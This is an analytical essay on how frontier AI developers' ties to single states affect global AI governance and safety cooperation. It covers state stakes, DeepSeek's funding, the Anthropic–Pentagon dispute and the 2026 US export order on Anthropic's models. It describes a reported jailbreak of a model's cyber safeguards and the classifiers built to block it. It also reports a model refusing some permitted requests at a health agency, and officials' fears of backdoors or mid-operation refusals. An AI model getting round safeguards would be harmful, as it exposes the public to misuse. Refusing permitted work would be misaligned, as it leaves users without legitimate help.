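# AI developers tied to one nation: the risk to global governance and to cooperation on safety

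## The question, its terms and the two arguments

The few organisations that train AI models at or near the highest current capability are usually called frontier developers. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Mistral, in Paris, is the main European contender. Each answers to at least one government, and several of these relationships grew closer during 2026. The US government temporarily barred foreign users from two Anthropic models, asked OpenAI to hold back a model, and discussed owning part of both companies. In China, state investors supplied more than a quarter of the money in DeepSeek's second funding round.

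People disagree about whether AI developers' ties to one nation matter beyond the countries concerned. Global governance of AI means the rules, bodies and agreements through which many states jointly steer the technology. Safety cooperation means joint work across borders to prevent harm from AI, such as shared testing, incident warnings, exchange of safety research and checks on commitments. One side holds that developers who depend on a single state make both harder to achieve, and for a long time. The other side responds either that national leadership makes safe development possible, or that strategic technologies have always had such ties and rivals cooperated anyway.

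### Hogarth's forecast of 2018

Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor who later became chair of Britain's safety institute, set out the worry in *AI Nationalism* in 2018. (A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks; Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute.) Hogarth expected machine learning to unsettle economies, warfare and scientific research so badly that governments would have to act. He listed nine things a state can do, roughly from the most to the least common at the time: fund research, set standards that suit its own companies, subsidise venture capital, invest directly in key companies, become their big customer, block foreign takeovers, block foreign investment, block partnerships with foreign companies, and nationalise. He expected much more activity towards the bottom of that list over the next few years.

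Hogarth's forecasts have a mixed record. Governments have increased their direct investment in AI developers and buy more from them, but none has nationalised OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral. Hogarth expected no American antitrust action against Google or Amazon, because he thought the US government would want them strong against China, but it sued Google in 2020 and Amazon in 2023.

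He did not welcome the nationalism he forecast. He called it "a dangerous path" and hoped AI would become a global public good under a non-profit world organisation, something between Wikipedia and the United Nations. He named OpenAI, then a non-profit, as a step in that direction. Yet the essay that gave the worry its name also recommended a mild form of nationalism. He wanted the United Kingdom to protect and fund its own AI companies in the meantime, since small countries with a strong position would be heard when the global questions came up.

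Later writers used the term more critically. An essay from the AI Now Institute, an American research group that is sceptical of the industry, identifies AI nationalism mainly with rhetoric about an arms race whose winner gains economic, political and military dominance. The institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection on industrial policy around the world, argues that the national policies it surveys have largely reinforced the idea that AI deserves public money. This criticism is a useful caution, because a minister does not gain influence over a company by calling it a national asset. The means of influence need to be examined separately.

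### Five kinds of tie

A national tie is a relationship that gives one state influence over a developer. In practice, a relationship qualifies if the state could use it to change what the developer does.

Legal jurisdiction is the clearest case, because it works without the developer's consent. Courts can order a company to hand over data, and export controls, which are laws that forbid the transfer of a technology to foreigners or require a licence for it, can stop the company from serving customers abroad. Government contracts work through revenue and the fear of losing it, but they leave the developer a choice. Hogarth recounts that Google decided in 2018 not to renew a Pentagon contract after more than 4,000 employees protested.

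State ownership can give a government very different degrees of control over a developer. A passive shareholding provides dividends and little else, a voting share gives the government a say in decisions, and a "golden share", such as the one the U.S. government took in U.S. Steel in 2025, lets it veto some of them. A state can also control inputs the developer needs, such as chips, electricity, or a licence to build or release something, and that state need not be the developer's own. A developer may also profess a national mission. This is formally the weakest tie because nobody can enforce it, but it may influence staff, as well as officials who later remind the company of what it said.

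Being tied to a nation is different from having a headquarters there. A headquarters gives the state jurisdiction, but how much the state can then do depends on its laws and on who owns the company. DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had its head office in London, yet Hogarth complained that Britain had let its most promising AI company pass into foreign ownership. A state can also constrain a company based elsewhere, as American rules on chip sales constrain DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou.

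The term "national champion" is narrower and means a company that a state favours and expects to serve the national interest. Hogarth uses "domestic champions" more loosely, to mean world-leading companies with a home country. A developer can have strong ties to a state without being favoured by it. In 2026, for example, Anthropic was subject to American orders but was also on a Pentagon blacklist.

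### Proposals for a US government stake

The American debate moved fastest on ownership. On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump said the government might take equity in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He called this a partnership between the companies and the public.

Senator Bernie Sanders, from the opposite end of American politics, went much further. His bill would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in their own stock, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). A sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) would hold the shares, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) lists dividend payments and housing among the intended uses. According to IANS's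 *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026), a congressional report warned in August that the measure could face constitutional challenges.

OpenAI had raised the idea of a government stake earlier. Thubron, in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*, traces it to a 2025 conversation between the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Trump, and to a company paper of April 2026 that called for a "Public Wealth Fund" with a share for every citizen. Rai's *OpenAI discusses giving US govt 5% stake* summarises a Financial Times report of 2 July 2026 that gave the size of the stake. Under the plan it describes, leading American developers would each place 5 per cent of their equity in a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Eastern Eye's *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake* adds that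 the plan would include Anthropic, Google and Meta, that nobody knew whether they would agree, and that it would probably need an act of Congress. At OpenAI's valuation at the time, its 5 per cent was worth $42.6 billion.

Anthropic reportedly took no part in the talks about equity. It was instead exploring a "digital dividend", which would pay Americans out of taxes on the AI sector. The two schemes might have much the same effect on public finances, but they differ in how they tie developers to the nation, because a tax does not make the government a shareholder.

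The usual precedent is Intel. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take roughly 10 per cent of the chipmaker for up to $8.9 billion, with no seat on the board. (Thubron's figure of $11.1 billion includes subsidies that Intel had received earlier.) The stake is formally about as passive as ownership gets, but the lack of a board seat is poor evidence of how much influence the government has, given how the deal came about. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that Trump announced the deal only days after calling for the resignation of Intel's chief executive, and that by his own account he suggested the stake and the executive agreed.

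So far, not much has come of this for AI developers. The number 41 comes from the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes the stakes on free-market grounds. Its *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* reported in November 2026 that 15 deals had closed, four had partly closed and 22 had only been announced. The examples CBS News gives are in steel, minerals and chips, and none involves a frontier developer. In the autumn, Trump was still open to taking stakes in AI developers. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, a second-hand account of an interview with TIME magazine, reports that he answered "I might".

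By late November attention had shifted to Nvidia, which designs most of the chips the developers depend on. Trump told an interviewer he would have "loved" a stake but worried about legal exposure, including insider trading charges. CBS News also describes the White House as instrumental in returning Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive, so the government had influence at the supplier without owning a share.

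Meanwhile, OpenAI raised money from private investors. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the first money arrived on 6 November and that a group from the United Arab Emirates had joined the round. Habertürk's *OpenAI'ın değeri 1,25 trilyon dolar oldu* names MGX, a technology investment company in Abu Dhabi, as one of the investors.

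Trump, Sanders and Altman all justify public stakes in AI developers by saying that ordinary Americans should share in the profits. A report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, found that stakes in the government's wider portfolio could secure supplies of metals and components, though it also warned of cronyism. Cato's Tad DeHaven objects that a referee should not own part of a team. His objection is especially strong for AI, because a government with 5 per cent of every leading developer would profit from the release of models that its own testers might want to stop.

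### China's national AI team, state funds and the intelligence law

China named its favoured companies openly and early. In November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology endorsed four private companies to build "open innovation platforms". DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* lists them with their fields: Baidu for autonomous driving, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. Meng and Dai, in *China recruits Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent AI national team*, called them the first batch of national champions, and the companies became known as the "national team".

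SenseTime joined for computer vision in 2018. Ten more companies followed in August 2019, bringing the total to fifteen. *China Adds Huawei, Hikvision to National AI Innovation Platform* (Zhao, 2019) lists the ten as Huawei, Hikvision, Yitu, JD.com, MiningLamp, Megvii, Qihoo 360, Ping An, Tomorrow Advancing Life and Xiaomi.

Despite the martial name, companies applied to join, and experts convened by the ministry assessed them. *Ministry of Science and Technology Notice on the Publication of the Guidance*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, links the platforms to the State Council's 2017 plan to make China the world leader in AI by 2030. On DigiChina's reading, the government expected that a few large companies would make it easier to coordinate technical standards and that smaller ones could build on their platforms. The list is now out of date, since it does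 not include DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023.

DeepSeek's ties are financial instead. In June 2026 it took outside investment for the first time, about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Liang put in some 20 billion yuan himself and required nearly all the other investors to go through a partnership that he manages, which gave them no votes. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, the sole exception was the state's AI investment fund, which bought shares directly and kept its voting rights. The fund's contribution was small, around $150 million, though Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* reports that it had once planned to lead the round.

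The second round, in October, raised 105.5 billion yuan. The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* noted how many of the investors had state backing, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* listed some of China's most powerful state institutions among them. According to The Information's figures, as relayed by 杨 (2026) in *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光*, state investors, including China Mobile and China Telecom, provided about 27 per cent of the money, up from 2 per cent in the first round.

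That is a large increase in money but a much smaller one in control. 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, reports that the new investors hold their shares through a partnership with 17.265 per cent of the company, again without votes. If the state investors' share of that partnership matches their share of the money, they have an economic interest of roughly 4.7 per cent in DeepSeek, close to the stake that OpenAI offered Washington. The Chinese state also has a very small voting share, while the American plan leaves unclear whether Washington would have one.

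In China, the state's influence over companies depends less on ownership than on law. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with law, and Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask for that help. The law applies to DeepSeek and Alibaba regardless of who owns them. American law also compels companies; the CLOUD Act of 2018, for instance, requires service providers to hand over data they control, wherever they store it, in response to a warrant or similar legal process. The American duty is narrower, and providers can challenge it in court, whereas the Chinese law creates no comparable procedure. The text of Article 7 does not show how often agencies have used it on AI developers, so the duty alone does not prove that the state directs them day to day.

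### Six developers compared

In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that a Chinese state fund had bought 1 per cent of an Alibaba subsidiary. In June 2025 Mistral presented its computing service, which runs on Nvidia chips, as an alternative to American and Chinese suppliers. When it announced its September 2025 funding round, it named Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, among its shareholders. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement to use Mistral's models.

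| Developer | Legal jurisdiction | Government contracts | State ownership | Inputs a state controls | Professed mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States; has filed for a US listing (Rai, July 2026) | US defence award (Defense Department, July 2025); agreement with the UAE energy company ADNOC (Habertürk, Nov 2026) | No US stake; 5% under discussion (Rai, July 2026) | Release: delayed GPT-5.6 at Washington's request (Rai, July 2026) | Public goods for society (its 2018 charter, in Hogarth); a wealth fund for citizens (Thubron, June 2026) |
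| Anthropic | United States; has filed for a US listing (Rai, July 2026) | US defence award (Defense Department, July 2025); later on a Pentagon blacklist while another US agency used its models (Thubron, June 2026) | No US stake; not in the talks (Thubron, June 2026) | Release: US order closed two models to foreign nationals, then lapsed (Rai, July 2026) | A "digital dividend" for Americans (Rai, July 2026) |
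| Google | United States (Hogarth, 2018) | Let one Pentagon contract lapse (Hogarth, 2018); US defence award (Defense Department, July 2025) | No US stake; OpenAI's plan would include it (Eastern Eye, July 2026) | Has AI chips of its own (The Information, 2026) | A founder wanted the world's militaries to work with international companies (Hogarth, 2018) |
| DeepSeek | China (National Intelligence Law, 2017) | US agencies may not use it (The Standard, Oct 2026) | State AI fund has votes (The Decoder, June 2026); state investors gave 27% of second round (杨, Oct 2026) | US limits on chip sales (Mint, June 2026) | General AI and open-source models, in line with Beijing's self-sufficiency goal (Mint, June 2026) |
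| Alibaba | China (National Intelligence Law, 2017) | Ministry-endorsed smart-city platform (DigiChina, on 2017) | 1% of a subsidiary (Financial Times, Jan 2023) | US limits on chip sales (Mint, June 2026) | Member of the "national AI team" (Meng and Dai, Nov 2017) |
| Mistral | France and the European Union (its seat in Paris, 2025) | French armed forces agreement (the ministry, Jan 2026) | Minority stake of Bpifrance (Mistral, Sept 2025) | Nvidia chips, subject to US export controls (Mistral, June 2025) | An alternative to American and Chinese suppliers (Mistral, June 2025) |

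Not all the entries under contracts show a government purchase. Reports on DeepSeek's funding name state investors but not state customers, and a ministry's endorsement of Alibaba's platform is a looser tie than a purchase order.

Even so, jurisdiction is the only tie that all six have in full, and a government acquires it without spending anything. The phrase "tied to one nation" also fits some columns better than others. Mistral has a French public shareholder but uses chips that the US government could withhold. DeepSeek has trained its newer models to run on Huawei's chips, yet the rising price of Nvidia's was one reason it doubled its fundraising target. OpenAI takes money from Abu Dhabi, and xAI took $3 billion from Humain, a Saudi company. These ties differ in the influence they give, since an investor in Abu Dhabi can sell its shares, while the US government got a model delayed.

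### The argument for concern

In its fullest form the case against relying on such developers has five premises.

1. Leading developers are becoming tied to single states.
2. These ties change what the developers put first.
3. The ties obstruct safety cooperation between countries.
4. The ties split standards and institutions.
5. These effects last.

The conclusion is that dependence on developers tied to one nation harms the long-run prospects of global governance and of cooperation on safety. "Long-run" here means that the effects outlast the governments and companies that caused them.

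The claim about priorities needs a comparison with developers that have no government behind them. Investors, customers and rivals distort those developers' choices too. The critic therefore has to show that a state pulls a developer further from safety, or from the interests of people in other countries, than the market alone would.

The claim about cooperation rests on two mechanisms, secrecy and suspicion. A state that regards a model as a strategic asset will not want foreigners to examine it or learn how it fails. A foreign government may also discount safety findings from a company that answers to its rival. Both mechanisms affect verification, which is how one party checks that another keeps an agreement.

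But there is a serious argument that cooperation requires some ties. A government without any hold on its developers cannot promise anything on their behalf. Two states that want an incident channel (an agreed line on which they warn each other of serious AI accidents or attacks) need companies to tell them when something has gone wrong, and a state needs some form of tie to get that information. So the premise has to be that certain ties, used in certain ways, prevent cooperation, not that ties as such do.

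Fragmentation, in which countries' rules, tests or institutions conflict or are not accepted abroad, is a separate matter. Two countries can exchange warnings every week while refusing to recognise each other's test results, or follow the same rules and tell each other nothing. Evidence for one claim therefore does not support the other.

Persistence is probably the hardest of the five to establish, because most of the events are recent. The American order against Anthropic's models lasted weeks. DeepSeek's investors may not sell for five years. A provision in the Senate's defence bill would let the Pentagon buy stakes in suppliers of minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries through 2037, well past the present administration, but it does not cover AI developers. To last for decades, an effect needs the support of a statute, a shareholding, a standard that industry has built around, or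 a settled habit of mistrust. An effect in China can last a long time without outliving its cause, because the party-state has governed since 1949, whereas American administrations change every four or eight years.

A more general difficulty is that rivalry may produce both the ties and the lack of cooperation. In Hogarth's account, the technology raises the stakes, rivalry follows, and states then turn to their companies. If rivalry does produce both, cutting the ties would leave the two governments as wary of each other as before. The argument holds only if the ties do some harm beyond that done by the rivalry itself.

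### Two replies

The first reply is that ties to one nation do change what developers do, but for the better, because they support a national lead that makes the world safer. A lead is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next in capability. On this view, somebody will build dangerous systems first, and it is better for the leader to be a country whose government answers to its citizens. A developer with a lead can use that time for testing and repairs that it would skip in a close race. A government with influence over the developer can insist that it does so, and can help protect its models from theft.

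Much depends on how the leader uses the time its lead gives it. Eastern Eye reports that Washington lifted its controls on Anthropic's models after the company agreed to additional security measures, which is the kind of bargain meant in the reply. But CoinGape reports that Trump cites competition with China as a reason to keep development moving, even as the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for a slower pace. A government that thinks this way will try to extend its lead and may never feel able to give any of it up.

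The second reply is that little of this is new. States have always kept strategic technologies under close control, rivals with their own nuclear laboratories and national oil companies still reached agreements, and AI is similar enough for the comparison to hold. Hogarth himself uses the nuclear and oil parallels, and quotes the oil historian Daniel Yergin on how Washington at times promoted the big oil companies abroad and at times attacked them at home. That pattern looks much like 2026. The reply is weakest in its claim that AI is similar enough. Hogarth noted that private companies were ahead of any state in machine learning, which was not true of the bomb, and that the technology affects nearly every field of policy at once. A state that wants to trade away some freedom of action in AI may find it much harder to specify what it is giving up.

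People often give the two replies together, but they are less compatible than they seem. The first holds only if the ties are strong enough to change how a developer behaves, and the second only if they are loose or harmless enough that cooperation with rivals continues much as before. Both can be true only if governments use their influence to make developers more careful at home but not to stop them from working with foreigners.

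## What happens when a developer and its government disagree

When a developer and its government want the same thing, an outsider cannot tell which of them decided. A company that sells to its country's army and says its country must stay ahead may be under government pressure, or it may believe it is right to do both. A disagreement is more informative because one side has to give way, and how it does so shows how much influence the government has.

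Public disagreements are an unrepresentative sample, because a company that expects to lose may give in before anyone outside hears of it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence research institute RUSI, notes that OpenAI and Google stayed largely quiet while Anthropic fought the Pentagon, and looked for their own deals with the national security agencies. Such silence could mean that a company agrees with the government or that it is being cautious.

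### Anthropic's two restrictions

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was a satisfied customer of Anthropic until the autumn of 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the history, most of which neither side disputes. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024, and the department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Throughout this period, the terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These restrictions were only contractual, and Anthropic could not see how the military used the model and had no technical means of enforcing them.

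The dispute began when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted a clause permitting "all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered such a clause for all its AI contracts. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law does not address. He also offered repeatedly to help the department move to another supplier.

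On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If he refused, the department would name Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created for suppliers that someone might use to sabotage military systems. Hegseth said he might instead declare the company essential under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

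Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and similar agencies. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He made the formal determinations on 3 March, under two statutes.

### The Pentagon's reasons

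On the Pentagon's account, the dispute was more about who sets the limits on military use than about what those limits should be. Hegseth's main objection was that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, within the law, and that a supplier whose terms are stricter than the law is trying to seize a veto. The department also denied wanting either of the forbidden uses. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, department spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement.

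Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, added operational reasons in a four-page memorandum of 2 March. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate, and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also wrote that the model might "drift" as the company introduced new data, and that a black box from a hostile supplier could hide biases or backdoors.

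The rest of Michael's complaints were about Anthropic's conduct. He said the company wanted a role in approving operations, and later explained that in one meeting it had offered exceptions to its limits if the department called for permission in real time. He accused it of using private negotiations for its own publicity and of growing hostile in the press. He also objected that its leadership had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation that the existing contract allowed. In court, the department added that Claude had refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the public health agency.

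Michael was still making the case on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. In a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he argued that the department's supply chain consists of weapons developers, so software they may not use for weapons is a risk to it. He described bans on weapons development and battlefield management, a longer list than the two restrictions the California court found still in dispute.

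### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The statute before her concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was one. By then the department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. It did not answer Anthropic's evidence that the company could not reach, alter or switch off a model once the military had it. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust the company.

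Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by denying it a hearing. She relied heavily on the government's inconsistency. Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as indispensable a few days before he declared it dangerous. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract that they were "very close".

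The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September by two votes to one. It applied a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may interfere with a system. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority read this wording to mean that a supplier can be a risk without bad intent. The majority also held that the exclusion arose from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not from its public advocacy.

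The majority thought the department's fear reasonable because a model that refused to cooperate during an operation could lead to deaths, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge would have required malice under this statute too. Unlike the other court, the D.C. Circuit took the Pentagon's better argument seriously. A developer decides in training what its model will refuse, so a customer depends on the developer's judgement even if the model has no backdoor. But the evidence for the fear was thin. The refusals at the health agency came from the ordinary commercial model, which the military does not use, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

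The rulings give Anthropic a partial victory. Lin's injunction protects it from the wider ban, but the Pentagon may still keep it out of defence contracts, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed to win only once. By September the department was already moving its classified work to other models, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

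On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question broad enough to justify a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

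All this suggests that a contract gives a government fairly little power over a developer with plenty of other customers. The government could make refusal expensive, and Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But it kept its terms, and in November it went public at a value of almost $2 trillion. A smaller company might have signed. The government also depended on Anthropic, since according to CNBC, as relayed by Freedom Bunker, the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed.

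Later developers will have less room to limit how the government uses their technology. A national security directive issued on 5 June requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that set such limits, according to *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a comment from Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute. A developer that wants federal work therefore has to give up these limits before it starts negotiating, and if it does so quietly, the public will not learn from a lawsuit that it wanted them.

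### The order of 12 June 2026

A week after that directive, the government used an instrument that left Anthropic much less choice. The dispute concerned a family of models that were unusually good at finding software flaws. In April, under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic had given an early version, Mythos, to a small group of vetted organisations so that they could repair their own systems. On 9 June it released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 was released to the public with safeguards that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards lifted, was released only to trusted partners.

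Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export control directive requiring it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

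The US government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone, Americans included. Blocking access from other countries would not have been enough, because under the doctrine of "deemed exports", giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it. Anthropic would have had to sort its users by nationality, and ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that it had no way of doing so. Many requests also reach a model through other companies' software, which makes users even harder to identify. A full shutdown was the only sure way to comply immediately, though the government had not ordered one.

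#### The government's concern and Anthropic's objection

Officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests to get round a model's safeguards. *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* (Johnson) traces the order to a report from Amazon, whose researchers claimed to have got past Fable's protections against cyberattacks. The administration concluded that others would soon do the same and that people who meant harm would gain access to the model's full abilities. Anthropic had itself encouraged this fear by warning, when it released Fable 5, that without the safeguards the model "could be misused to cause serious damage" (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*).

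Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) the same evening, complaining that the letter gave no details of the danger and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The method, as the company understood it, amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. This had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model proof against every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted a statute to govern that power, with a transparent process and technical grounds.

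Anthropic later tested the claim on other models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but Johnson writes that by all accounts the abilities in Amazon's report were not new. If so, the order denied foreigners something they could already get from China.

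#### The return of the models

The government withdrew its controls in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a select group of companies and agencies, all of them American. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available to the public worldwide again the next day.

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them. It trained new classifiers (small AI systems that watch for harmful requests) to block the technique in Amazon's report. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, stress-tested the new safeguards. Anthropic says they block the technique 99.9 per cent of the time, but acknowledges that they will also block more harmless programming requests. According to ITPro, Anthropic also committed to giving the government more early access to models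 that matter for national security, sharing information about jailbreaks and misuse, and working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is.

Lutnick's letter reserved the department's right to reconsider and to impose a licence requirement again, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine.

#### Which governments lost access

The public outside the United States had no access to Fable 5 for 19 days. Foreign governments cared mostly about Mythos and waited longer for it. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days. On 2 July, Chatham House wrote only that the EU would now "presumably" get it back.

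Australian security agencies had used a preview of Mythos for about two weeks when the ban came. They still lacked access after the controls ended, and Anthropic said only that it was working with the government to extend access to more domestic and foreign partners. The agencies therefore went without Mythos for at least 19 days, and the full length of the interruption is uncertain.

The ban also covered safety institutes outside the United States. The best-documented case is Britain's AI Security Institute, which had spent the weeks before the launch helping Anthropic look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards. Its foreign staff lost access to the model, so they could not test the alleged jailbreak on it while the US government was deciding what to do. According to a later ITPro headline, Anthropic withheld the next version, Mythos 5.1, from the institute before release, but the headline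 alone is not evidence that the US government ordered this.

#### Assessments of the order

Chatham House thought the order was bad for security. It argued that blocking a finished model does nothing to slow the development of the next one, and that shutting out allies and their safety institutes weakens the shared evidence countries would need in a common emergency. It was just as critical of the reversals, because allies could not plan around a policy that changed three times in three weeks.

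RUSI was more concerned with how the government had made the decision. It calls the process "securitisation", which means treating a question as a threat so urgent that a few officials may settle it outside ordinary politics. The EU's AI Act also lets officials demand access to a model, but the rules for doing so are published. The American order came in a letter, ten days after an executive order set up early government access to models above a classified threshold.

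RUSI also warned of what it called capture. Without a common standard, each developer bargains with the government alone, and one that the Pentagon has just blacklisted is in a poor position to refuse anything. Anthropic made commitments on early access to recover its models, which fits this account well, although the company had cooperated with government testers before and may have been willing to make them anyway.

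The best defence of the order starts with how little officials knew on 12 June. The developer had said that the safeguards protected the public from serious damage, and a large technology company had reported that it could get past them. A suspension can be lifted within weeks, but nobody can undo an attack. Congress had passed no law for recalling an unsafe model, so export control was the available tool. On this reading, the system worked because the government stopped a product, investigated it, obtained better safeguards and then lifted the suspension.

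This defence has considerable merit, and RUSI itself accepts that reasonable arguments exist for giving the most capable models only to vetted users. But it justifies a pause for everyone better than a ban on foreigners. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can, and an Australian defender is no more dangerous than an American one. Mike Britton, a security executive quoted by ITPro, praised the rollout of Mythos to selected American organisations because they were vetted and would use it to repair software. Those are good criteria, and an allied security agency could also meet them.

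The order also seemed inconsistent with other American policy. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the bureau that stopped Fable was allowing exports of advanced AI chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds. Johnson reports that Padilla called the approach ad hoc and transactional.

It is unclear how much the allies' complaints contributed to the reversal. European leaders met Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit in June, but according to RUSI they did not discuss the directive. Keven Knight, who runs a security company, told ITPro that the United States could not keep the models restricted for long because a Chinese firm had just launched a rival to Mythos. Lutnick also mentioned American leadership in AI when he announced the approval of Fable. If competition with China ended the ban, allies regained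 access as a side effect and have no particular reason to expect the same result next time.

### A request to OpenAI

In late June OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6, which it first gave to a small group of trusted partners. According to Information Age, the company said it was delaying the full launch at the government's request and did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default.

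In OpenAI's case, the government didn't need an export order. The executive order of 2 June had asked developers to voluntarily submit models for 30 days of testing before general release, a period reportedly cut from 90 days after lobbying. OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose two products overnight, so it had good reason to treat a request as more than a request. RUSI remarks of the directive that a government can also command what a company offers voluntarily.

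The case is less clear than Anthropic's in one respect, because OpenAI has released models in stages since GPT-2 in 2019 and might have limited this release anyway. The delay therefore does not show how much the government changed. OpenAI's stated reluctance is better evidence of the government's influence, because it shows that the company went along with a process it disagreed with.

A request is also much harder to contest than a formal order. Anthropic could challenge the supply chain designations in court because a named official had signed determinations under specific statutes. A company that has agreed to wait has no order to appeal, and neither does a foreign customer who has to wait with it.

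### Manus and the travel limits in China

Disputes between Chinese companies and their government rarely become public, so the test works less well in China. The clearest exception is Manus, a start-up whose AI agents carry out tasks for users. Manus builds on other companies' models, so it is not a frontier developer, but its case shows how far Beijing's influence extends.

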